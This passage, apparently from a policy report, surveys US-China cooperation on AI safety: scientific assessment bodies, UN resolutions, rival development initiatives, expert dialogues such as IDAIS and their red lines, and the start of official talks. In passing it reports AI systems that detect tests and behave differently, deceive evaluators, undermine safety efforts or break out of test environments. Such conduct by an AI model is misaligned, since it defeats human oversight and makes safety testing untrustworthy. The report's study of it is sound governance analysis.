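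The objection also assumes that all cooperation transfers capability, but there is a counterexample from the nuclear age. American engineers invented permissive action links, electronic locks inside nuclear weapons that prevent anyone from arming them without the right code. The United States had good reason to want Soviet weapons to be equally secure, because a rogue officer or a thief with a Soviet bomb could have destroyed an American city. Kissinger and Allison write that the superpowers found it worthwhile to discuss this danger and to tell each other what practices and technologies they used to reduce it. They don't mention either side delivering working locks, but a description can give a capable rival most of what it needs.

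The example shows that a leader can share a safety technique with an enemy out of self-interest. How far it applies to AI depends on the technique. A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, and methods for guarding a model against theft or shutting it down in an emergency likewise do not make the model more powerful. But training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army. Rivals would have to sort safety techniques much as the Shanghai academic wanted to sort uses of AI.

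Trump's conduct suggests that his objection limits cooperation but does not rule it out. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments announced an incident channel two days after he wrote that he wanted to leave AI where it was.

### Cheating

A rival may promise restraint but race in secret. Kissinger and Allison noted that nuclear limits emerged where each side could check the other, and that AI is much harder to observe. Better verification methods may remove some of that difficulty, but the worked game shows a way to reduce the problem even without them.

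In that game, the cheated country gets 0 − *c*, and this low payoff makes trust so necessary. If the agreement covered less, or the victim noticed sooner and resumed racing, the victim might get 1.5 − *c* instead. With *c* at 3, the minimum chance of the rival's restraint that A needs would then fall from one half to one fifth. Tripling the danger, *c*, from 3 to 9 would have the same effect but is much less attractive. This is a strong argument for beginning with small commitments, even though they also prevent less harm.

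In some kinds of cooperation, a country has little to gain by cheating. A government that explains how it secures its models loses nothing if its rival ignores the advice. A country could gain far more by cheating on limits on training, because a secret violation could produce the lead that the limits were meant to prevent.

### Talks as a cover

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, thinks Beijing uses AI safety talks for purposes other than safety. Before the May 2026 summit, he wrote that China "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". By his account, American experts in earlier talks wanted to discuss safety while their Chinese counterparts wanted to discuss export controls, and China's priority was to catch up. If he is right, talks could give Chinese developers more time, win concessions on chips or reveal what American experts know.

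McGuire had first-hand knowledge of the policy, so his account deserves weight, but it is one side's account of a small number of meetings. On the Chinese side, the state-run newspaper Global Times accused "certain forces in Washington" of using AI risks as a pretext for stricter chip controls in *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative*. Each side suspects the other of talking about safety to gain an advantage in chips.

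Talks can be used to gain time only if someone slows down or relaxes a control because of them, and holding talks requires neither. During the Cold War, the United States tightened its chip controls while negotiating arms control with the Soviet Union, so a government can apply pressure and hold talks at the same time. The worry that talks will give a rival intelligence is harder to answer, because experts who discuss safety in enough detail to be useful will reveal something about their systems. Governments can limit what they reveal by choosing the subjects in advance and discussing incidents and procedures before the workings of particular models.

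### Waiting for a disaster

The roundtable participants may have been right that states act only after a catastrophe, and neither AI power has yet had even a scare like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

The nuclear record is mixed. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone what the bomb could do, yet the plan for international control failed the following year, so a disaster does not guarantee an agreement. But safeguards can also come without a disaster. According to Kissinger and Allison, the perceived risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch led to the invention of permissive action links before any such launch had happened.

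In the models, too, governments respond to the loss they expect, which can rise without a disaster. Roussel and colleagues think it has been rising since 2023 and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. But much of that evidence concerns the public and scientists, while the decision is made by a few leaders. If one of them believes that *c* is less than 1, he will not restrain his country's developers, however much trust there is.

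Trump's view appeared to change in the autumn of 2026. In September he said that people were warning about "things that won't happen". On 20 November, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", but did not say what these would be. The title of the post by jacquesthibs quotes him as saying of superintelligence that "it may be too super".

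## Shared scientific assessments and help for developing countries

In the worked game, each country decides whether to hold back based on its own estimate of the shared loss, *c*. If American and Chinese leaders rely on different evidence, their estimates may differ widely, and one country may race because its leaders see little danger. In 2019, French participants in the Paris roundtable proposed a remedy, an agreed baseline of facts about AI's harms and benefits. Another of the roundtables' five proposals was to use AI for health, education, food and infrastructure, which would mostly benefit countries that build no frontier models. Governments have since taken both ideas to international bodies. In 2024 the United States and China supported each other's plans there, but by 2026 they were promoting rival ones.

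### How the climate panel reaches agreement

The French proposal followed the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a body of governments that does no research of its own. Scientists write its reports from published work. According to the IPCC (2024) and the Swiss weather service, MeteoSwiss, a report goes through these steps:

1. Authors write a first draft, and other experts review it.
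2. Experts and governments comment on a second draft. The authors must answer the comments in writing.
3. Governments comment in writing on the final draft of a short summary for policymakers.
4. Delegates meet the scientists for several days, approve the summary line by line and accept the full report.

Governments approve the summary by agreeing to each sentence, but under IPCC (2018) procedures, accepting the full report means agreeing only that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced. Governments may change the summary's wording only where the full report supports the new version. This rule should prevent delegations from inserting false statements, although delegations can still soften true ones.

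The summary matters most because it is the part that politicians and journalists read (Hughes, 2024, *The Politics of Approval*). Governments will also find it awkward to dispute a sentence in negotiations after their delegates have approved it.

Requiring governments to agree on the text can weaken it. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC 'Summary for Policymakers'* describes a week in which delegates from 195 nations argued over edits, and the United States, China and Saudi Arabia succeeded in weakening the message. Governments also approve the outline before the writing starts, and some have tried to keep terms such as "fossil fuel" out of it. A full assessment cycle takes six to seven years, which would be too slow to be useful for AI.

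### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, commissioned a scientific assessment of advanced AI. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025 and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026. The team published two updates between the editions because the field had moved so quickly.

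More than 30 people wrote the second edition. Like the IPCC, they worked from existing research, put drafts through rounds of review and made no policy recommendations. Unlike the IPCC, they did not need government approval and had full discretion over the text. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated advisers, who gave only technical feedback.

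The International AI Safety Report sorts the dangers of AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as lost jobs. It also found that pre-release testing had become less reliable, because models more often detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Policymakers face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", because they may choose measures that do not work if they act early, but the harm may come first if they wait for proof.

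China nominated an adviser for the second edition, but the United States did not. The US Department of Commerce had put its name to the first edition. Bengio said the American government commented on earlier versions of the second edition but declined to sign the final version. He gave no reason, and the department did not respond to a journalist's question about it.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the second edition of the report, although the US government did not help with it. The list of industry reviewers includes no Chinese developer. The Chinese contribution came from the government's nominee and a few individuals, including two senior advisers from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

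A government that nominates an adviser to the report does not thereby accept its findings, and according to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent any government's views. Journalists often overstate this involvement by describing the report as backed by 30 countries. China's participation shows only that it is interested.

Signatures at the AI summits are just as hard to interpret. Both powers signed at Bletchley, but only the United States signed in Seoul in May 2024. In Paris in February 2025, China was among about 60 signatories, while the United States and Britain refused to sign. The United States and China were both among the more than 80 countries that signed a general, voluntary declaration in New Delhi in February 2026. The Trump administration kept its name off Bengio's report that same month, so its signature in New Delhi is weak evidence of its view of the science.

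### The United Nations panel

The UN created a second scientific body, with a wider subject and a more formal link to governments. World leaders agreed to create it in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology, and the General Assembly settled the details in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets the membership of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI at 40 people, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The panel must publish one report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and may add shorter briefs.

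The Assembly adopted these terms without a vote. The United States did not ask for one, though it did that same morning on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Six months later, under the same administration, the United States objected. When the list of members came up in February 2026, the American delegate demanded a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. China voted in favour, and its delegate asked the panel to make a "core issue" of capacity-building, which means helping countries that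 lack the skills and equipment for AI.

The vote did not keep Americans out. Two serve on the panel, as do two Chinese members, the most that either country may have.

The panel first met in March 2026 and published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. It reported that US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. It found growing evidence of AI agents violating instructions, and no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also listed open questions, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies and how much it adds to the risk of a deliberately created pandemic. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

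The Assembly limited the panel to non-military AI, so its members may not assess the risk of accidental war, an omission that matters a great deal for rival powers.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authors** | Scientists, from an outline that governments approve | More than 30 writers under an independent chair | 40 members whom the General Assembly appoints |
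| **Governments' part in the text** | They review drafts and approve the summary line by line | Their nominees give technical feedback | None; the panel has full discretion |
| **Interval** | Six to seven years | About a year, with updates | A year, with shorter briefs |

The division of labour between the two AI reports resembles one that the Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed before the UN panel existed. Carnegie recommended a separate, faster report on advanced AI, arguing that the UN would risk losing speed, focus and independence if it attempted both reports. However, Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and two of the panel's members were senior advisers to his other report. The panel also cites that report on the evidence dilemma. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it appears.

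### Are these bodies slow or captured?

Neither AI body is slow by IPCC standards, and the UN panel published less than five months after its appointment. Even so, annual reports may be too infrequent. The panel's members cited an estimate that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become roughly three to eight times longer between annual reports. A report can describe this trend, but its details will usually be out of date.

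Faster assessments also leave less time for review. Oweke notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the IPCC's long cycles allow extensive review. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, also reports that governments could not agree on detailed rules for the panel, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the members to invent their own procedures.

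The panel has faced several accusations of capture by outside interests. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel, which richer countries fiercely opposed. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Ukraine abstained from the vote on members because, its delegate said, the Russian nominee had close ties to state institutions, including a management post at a leading state-owned bank.

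*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed complaint. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not what each gave or on what conditions. It published no declarations of members' interests. It was supposed to document scientific disagreement, yet it presented a "broad consensus" and said only that no member need endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel criticises companies for testing their own models but relies heavily on evidence from those companies. Dignum joined in these criticisms despite having sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

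Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture, and the report itself is some evidence against it. The panel's members wrote that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill" and called for independent testing of the kind that drugs and aircraft undergo. Companies that controlled the panel would probably have removed those passages. The missing declarations are still a serious fault, because without them nobody can check a suspicion like Ukraine's.

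There is some evidence that a scientific assessment can influence governments even if none of them has approved it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July meeting of AI policy specialists held under the Chatham House rule. Participants said that the *International AI Safety Report*'s categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law. California's law on reporting AI incidents draws on the same report. If the participants are right, lawmakers in China and the United States have begun to use a common baseline, even though the US government would not endorse the report.

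For now, the independent model is better for AI because it produces a report whether or not the two powers are on good terms. Line-by-line approval, the IPCC's procedure, would have committed both governments more firmly. But it would also have allowed US delegates to hold up every sentence, and the United States voted against even the panel's membership.

Joining a shared assessment would require little of either government and would give it earlier warning of dangers in the other's models. The easiest way to cheat is to withhold evidence. The UN panel found that the test data government experts receive is mostly what developers choose to share. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer has published their trained parameters, so outsiders can download and examine them. To examine a closed model, outsiders need the company's permission. Databases of AI incidents, such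 as those at the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, may expose a concealed problem, but only after something has gone wrong.

### The two resolutions of 2024

American and Chinese cooperation on AI at the UN peaked in 2024, when each country co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution. Both resolutions passed without a vote. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) count them among the steps towards a system centred on the UN.

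In March the Assembly adopted the American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The Assembly encouraged governments to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, called on them to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law, and supported wider access for developing countries.

In July, the Assembly adopted China's resolution on capacity-building. It asked richer countries to help poorer ones with training, infrastructure, joint research and technology transfer on agreed terms. It also called for a non-discriminatory business environment, which fits China's complaints about American export controls, though the resolution does not mention those controls.

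Both resolutions exclude military AI. Neither obliges any country to contribute a particular sum or provides a way to check whether countries keep their promises, and a country could ignore either one without technically violating it. This helps to explain why the United States and China supported each other's resolutions. The United States could accept language about fair access, and China could accept language about human rights, because neither country would have to change its conduct.

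The United States and China then worked mostly separately. In September 2024 the US State Department and eight American companies announced a partnership worth more than $100 million to widen access to AI. China and Zambia founded a group of countries at the UN to promote capacity-building. The UN produced a study of voluntary ways to pay for such help. Two years after the resolutions, Secretary-General António Guterres had not yet set out his proposals but promised to do so "soon", according to the United Nations (2026).

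The two resolutions also reflect a lasting difference in priorities. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting at which the panel presents its work, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and was open to all 193 member states. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The second meeting, in New York in May 2027, will be harder because its co-chairs must seek agreement among governments on priorities for international AI governance. A third meeting is not yet assured.

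### China's organisation and America's exports

In July 2025, within days of each other, China and the United States announced separate plans for spreading AI abroad. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme of American AI exports.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared China's plan for the organisation with 14 other international bodies, agreements and laws. They scored each one's emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted a score for its emphasis on rights and safety. The Chinese organisation scored +2, the EU's AI Act −2, and the UN panel and Dialogue together 0. China's plan was unusual in combining membership open to any sovereign state, no test of values and an agenda built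 around development. The researchers also looked for five features of a working institution, which were a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. In June 2026 the Chinese organisation had only one of them. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University. They judged the Chinese plan by its founding statements but several of the others by negotiated law, which is usually less generous in tone.

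Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. Asia Times (2026) reports partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, which would match if the 29 include China. Chinese officials also released an action plan covering eight areas, including computing, open systems and security. Guterres spoke at the opening of the conference (McNeil, 2026), so the UN's leadership does not seem to treat the new organisation as an enemy. Participants in the July meeting were less impressed, pointing to few high-level signatories, no Western members and few African ones, and some thought the organisation was more show than commitment. Participants also thought China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

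Under the American programme, groups of companies sell chips, data systems, models, security and applications as a package, and federal agencies can help buyers with finance. In December 2025 the State Department launched a related initiative, Pax Silica, which concerns the supply of chips and minerals. It had 24 signatories by June 2026. At its second summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting AI-led growth. The funding is modest so far, and the department expects to make three grants of between $1 million and $50 million each.

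The United States has also undermined its own offer. Tucker and colleagues report that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control powers to make Anthropic disable two of its newest models worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days. Many Pax Silica signatories then wanted assurances that they would keep access to American models.

### What the recipients get

Panama shows that a country can take sides and get little AI in return. In February 2025, days after a visit by the US secretary of state, its president announced that Panama would leave the Belt and Road Initiative, China's infrastructure programme. In June 2026 the country joined Pax Silica. The first project planned there is a system to verify the origin of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals and speed them through customs. It will start as a pilot with Panama's ports, and other members will follow if it works. The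 system may increase Panama's trade and will give the United States a better view of its supply chain. But the UN panel found that countries benefit from AI when they also have their own data, skills and institutions, and a customs system provides little of these.

Other countries and companies have avoided committing fully to either power. Participants in the July meeting said that some firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were too expensive or hard to get, and that others were using both. One African roundtable speaker had planned to do much the same in 2020. Competition helps such buyers because each seller has to improve its offer. It harms them if either power requires them to buy only from its side, and several participants feared that the two initiatives together would further divide the world into two camps.

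The kind of model matters as much as the country that supplies it. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers keeps its data at home, and no foreign government can switch the model off. But the UN panel warned that users can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot see or stop misuse. If the most dependable AI for poorer countries is also the easiest to misuse, help with development will increase the risk of attacks by third parties, which threaten both powers. An American government worried about that risk has its own reason to ensure cheap, reliable access to models whose safeguards stay in place.

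## Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts

In 2021 Burrows and Mueller-Kaler hoped that unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese would eventually lead to negotiations between their governments, but they had no example of this happening. Two long-running series of talks now provide some evidence, one among scientists who fear that people could lose control of AI and the other among specialists in national security.

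### How the talks work

A think tank, university or foundation usually convenes unofficial talks and chooses the participants, who speak only for themselves. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one series since 2019. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* says that the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the series and that the two teams met quietly in neutral countries.

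Participants in such talks commonly follow the Chatham House rule against attributing remarks. A Chinese scholar can admit that a policy at home is failing, and an American can criticise export controls, without being quoted by name. But outsiders cannot tell whether a remark came from a government adviser or from a professor giving a personal view, and they depend mostly on what the groups choose to publish.

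Results reach officials through briefings, those publications, and participants with experience inside government. Colin Kahl, who led the American team at the Brookings talks in 2025, had been under secretary of defense for policy.

Governments tolerate the talks because they take up little of officials' time and are easy to disown. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings talks, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that experts can look for overlap between the two countries' policies while governments keep "total deniability". He adds that officials rarely have time for 100 hours of dialogue or a 50-page study.

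A government mainly risks giving away information. *Topics for Track IIs*, a paper from the American AI policy institute IAPS, warns that experts could unintentionally disclose how capable their country's AI is. There is little to cheat on because neither side has promised anything, but participants can still misdescribe their country's policy or come mainly to gather intelligence, and the other side may not find out until much later.

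### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023. They were Yoshua Bengio, who now chairs the *International AI Safety Report*; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the meetings. Each of the five so far has ended with a joint statement.

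The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, one aim was to inform talks between governments. In the resulting statement, IDAIS (2023), the scientists asked governments to register models above a certain capability, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. They wanted AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. They also called for "red lines" that would require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them, but did not say what the lines should be.

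**Beijing, March 2024.** The second meeting supplied the list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names five:

- **Replication or improvement:** no AI system should be able to make copies or better versions of itself unless people expressly agree and take part.
- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
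- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Most of these lines forbid an ability, so developers would have to find out what a model can do before it hurts anyone. The scientists put the burden of proof on developers. They also wanted countries to lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules too weak. Accepting this would be a serious concession for either power. The terms "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" have no agreed measure, so the wording is open to dispute.

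The signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, and the head of research at ByteDance. On the second day, the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' own account, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything.

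The third meeting, held in Venice in September 2024, took up the problem of enforcing the Beijing list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for agreements on emergencies, including incident reporting and contingency plans. It also called for developers of the most capable models to make a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the system is safe. Finally, it called for research into verification, so that a state could check the claims of developers and eventually of other states, using methods that ranged from independent audits to mechanisms built into AI chips.

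Focusing on verification made the proposals more realistic. In the example game, a country that restrains itself while its rival secretly races gets the worst result, and a list of forbidden abilities does not prevent that. The scientists also asked governments to treat cooperation on safety as separate from competition over capabilities.

**Shanghai, July 2025.** At the fourth meeting, which was about deception by AI systems, participants including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton stated that some systems already showed the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. They called for red lines that countries could verify and an international body to coordinate the verification. They again met senior Chinese officials and company executives.

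**London, April 2026.** The fifth statement, printed in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), is mostly about attacks by third parties. The scientists expected groups with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and biological misuse to follow. They wanted legally binding thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and early access for defenders so they could repair their systems first. For biology, they asked for research on removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight models, and for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

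The London statement does not mention red lines or checks by one state on another. Washington and Beijing could each carry out most of its recommendations domestically, so it is a form of coordination and much easier to accept. It also does less to address loss of control over AI, which it mentions only as a later danger.

The scientists say AI has since approached or crossed several of the Beijing lines. They reported deceptive behaviour in 2025, and in 2026 that some models could carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks. Neither government has made the list binding, so it has not yet worked as a limit.

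### Security specialists and companies

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue deals mainly with the danger of accidental war. It began in July 2019, when Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the Tsinghua centre, at a forum in Beijing. The first round followed in October. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Chris Meserole, one of the founders on the American side, says the founders feared an arms race in which misunderstanding led to a war neither country wanted. They started with two countries because nuclear norms had begun between the superpowers and spread from there.

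The teams had held 14 rounds of talks by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026). They agreed that weapons using AI should comply with the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and operate under appropriate human oversight. They also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

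The Brookings and Tsinghua teams' most practical product is a glossary, released in August 2024. It compares the definitions that each government's agencies had published for terms such as "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". Chinese participants in the Atlantic Council's roundtables had complained that the two countries had no shared definition of AI, but the teams did not try to write one. Negotiators can at least use the glossary to see when the other side means something different by the same word.

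Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, thinks the dialogue met its original aim of building understanding among the experts, but says tension between the countries made progress difficult and limited. The American participant Ryan Hass describes rounds with no apparent progress, followed by sudden advances.

Companies have played a smaller part in these talks. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023 to discuss AI's risks and encourage safety research. The Chinese experts came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions, and the large Chinese developers did not attend. IDAIS, however, got Chinese company leaders to sign its statement in Beijing.

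### What the two sides have to talk about

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line in the original, marked 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed, and then graded how far the two countries agreed. They graded agreement "strong" if most or all of the material showed a shared understanding, "moderate" if there was some overlap but also key differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

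| Overlap | Risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| **Moderate** | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
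| **Weak** | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and compute; liability; pilot schemes |

The areas of strong agreement are rather bland, since no government is likely to favour unreliable AI. Areas of moderate agreement give negotiators more to work on. Both countries' documents mention chemical and biological weapons, for example, but the question in American documents is how much a model adds to what an attacker could do anyway. A Chinese test from a think tank linked to the industry ministry grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as forbidden content. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to answer and still fail the American one if a determined user could get round the refusal.

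American and Chinese documents differ in a similar way on auditing. The American ones favour outside auditors for their independence, while the Chinese ones tend to treat them as an option for companies that cannot audit themselves.

Privacy was the only risk with weak overlap between American and Chinese documents. The American documents put more emphasis on technologies that protect personal data, but the weak overlap may partly reflect the choice of documents. Siddiqui and colleagues concentrated on AI policies and acknowledge that they could have missed agreement in related laws, including China's Personal Information Protection Law.

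The other limits are more serious. The team gathered the documents in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's order on AI. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, so the American position the study describes is partly out of date. Two coders graded each overlap independently and settled their differences by discussion, but the team calculated no formal measure of agreement between coders, so another team might well grade some of the moderate cases differently. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which gives him an interest in finding topics for dialogue, though it counts in the study's favour that it reports weak results.

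Siddiqui and colleagues would leave dangerous capabilities and the theft of models to official talks. They suggest that experts use unofficial talks to compare the two countries' experience with registering models and setting compute thresholds, and that scientists discuss how to use AI to make other AI safer.

### From a meeting to an official text

If expert talks influenced a government, a shared idea should appear first in the experts' text, in fairly distinctive words, and the experts should have had some contact with the government. Warnings about AI that deceives people or copies and improves itself are a useful test because they appear both in IDAIS statements and in documents from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee.

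| Date | Text | What it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | IDAIS, Oxford | Red lines, with no list |
| February 2024 | TC260 standard | Models able to deceive humans, replicate or modify themselves |
| March 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing | Systems that copy or improve themselves, or mislead designers and regulators |
| July 2025 | IDAIS, Shanghai | Evidence of deception; verifiable red lines |
| September 2026 | TC260 framework | Models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments |

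The first Chinese text cannot have come from the Beijing list. Wasil and Durgin record that, a month before the scientists met, TC260 told companies in its standard to treat such models with caution. The scientists may have taken the idea from TC260, or both may have taken it from earlier research.

The talks more plausibly influenced the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Chinese authorities released on 14 September 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Its concern about AI deceiving evaluators is closer to the Beijing wording than the earlier standard was. IDAIS scientists had also presented their findings on deception to senior Chinese officials 14 months earlier, and a director at the industry ministry's think tank had signed them. But by 2026 officials could also have found the same worry in the *International AI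 Safety Report* and elsewhere. The talks probably helped to spread the idea in Beijing, though the framework might have read the same without them. The framework is only guidance, as the analyst Poe Zhao points out in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

Other apparent successes are harder to credit to the experts. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports a proposal for governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The Venice statement had called for incident reporting two years earlier, but Washington and Moscow had a hotline in 1963, so officials could easily have thought of an alert system without the experts. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a Chinese official who wanted humanity to be able to "press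 the stop button at critical moments". The Oxford statement had already called for rapid shutdown procedures, but the idea of an off switch is too obvious to attribute to anyone in particular.

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has a better claim to have helped, because its teams published their principle on nuclear decisions about seven months before Biden and Xi endorsed it in November 2024. But the timing does not show that the presidents needed the experts' help.

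### Independence and authority

Sceptics doubt that the Chinese participants are independent. Fu Ying signed three of the IDAIS statements, and most of her Chinese co-signatories work at universities, companies or institutes that cannot risk offending the government. In a 2026 essay, Xiao Qian asks Washington to change its mindset about China but does not ask Beijing for a comparable change.

The reply is that the Chinese experts' closeness to their government is useful because the talks are meant to reach it. The newsletter aisafetychina notes that these experts' views are not official policy but help to shape the debate in China. An outspoken dissident could speak more freely but would have no one in government to pass the message to. This is a good defence of the talks as a channel, but the same closeness means that a Chinese expert's signature may show only that the authorities did not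 object.

Even sincere experts may also be unrepresentative, because organisers tend to invite people who already worry about extreme risks. In *China is scared of AI* (2026), the analyst Kyle Chan argues that American safety experts too often assume China shares their fears. He thinks Chinese policymakers worry more about political and social instability and believe that self-improving AI is still far off. The *Qiushi* essay, published two months later, suggests that loss of control now gets more attention in Beijing than he allowed. But his warning still applies to the IDAIS statements, which are poor evidence of what either government believes.

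Critics object that the American experts cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf. Edelman accepts this and answers that the talks exist to supply ideas, which officials may take or ignore. That answer is convincing only if officials are listening. Kahl served under Biden, and Siddiqui and colleagues observed that Trump's officials avoided even the word "safety". IDAIS has a similar weakness, since its accounts of the first four meetings describe sessions with senior officials in China but none with those in the United States.

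The Brookings–Tsinghua talks began in Trump's first term and continued through Biden's and into Trump's second. When Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, specialists in both countries already had a glossary and nearly seven years' experience of talking to each other. Xiao and colleagues published suggestions for the official talks the following month.

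## The official AI dialogue and the incident channel

A promise to warn another country about dangerous AI has to come from a government, even if experts suggest it first. The American and Chinese governments agreed in 2023 to hold official talks on AI, met once, stopped, and began again in 2026. They have since promised each other an incident channel, though neither has said which office will answer it.

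### Geneva, 2024

President Biden and President Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American delegation. The Chinese Foreign Ministry department that handles North America led the Chinese delegation.

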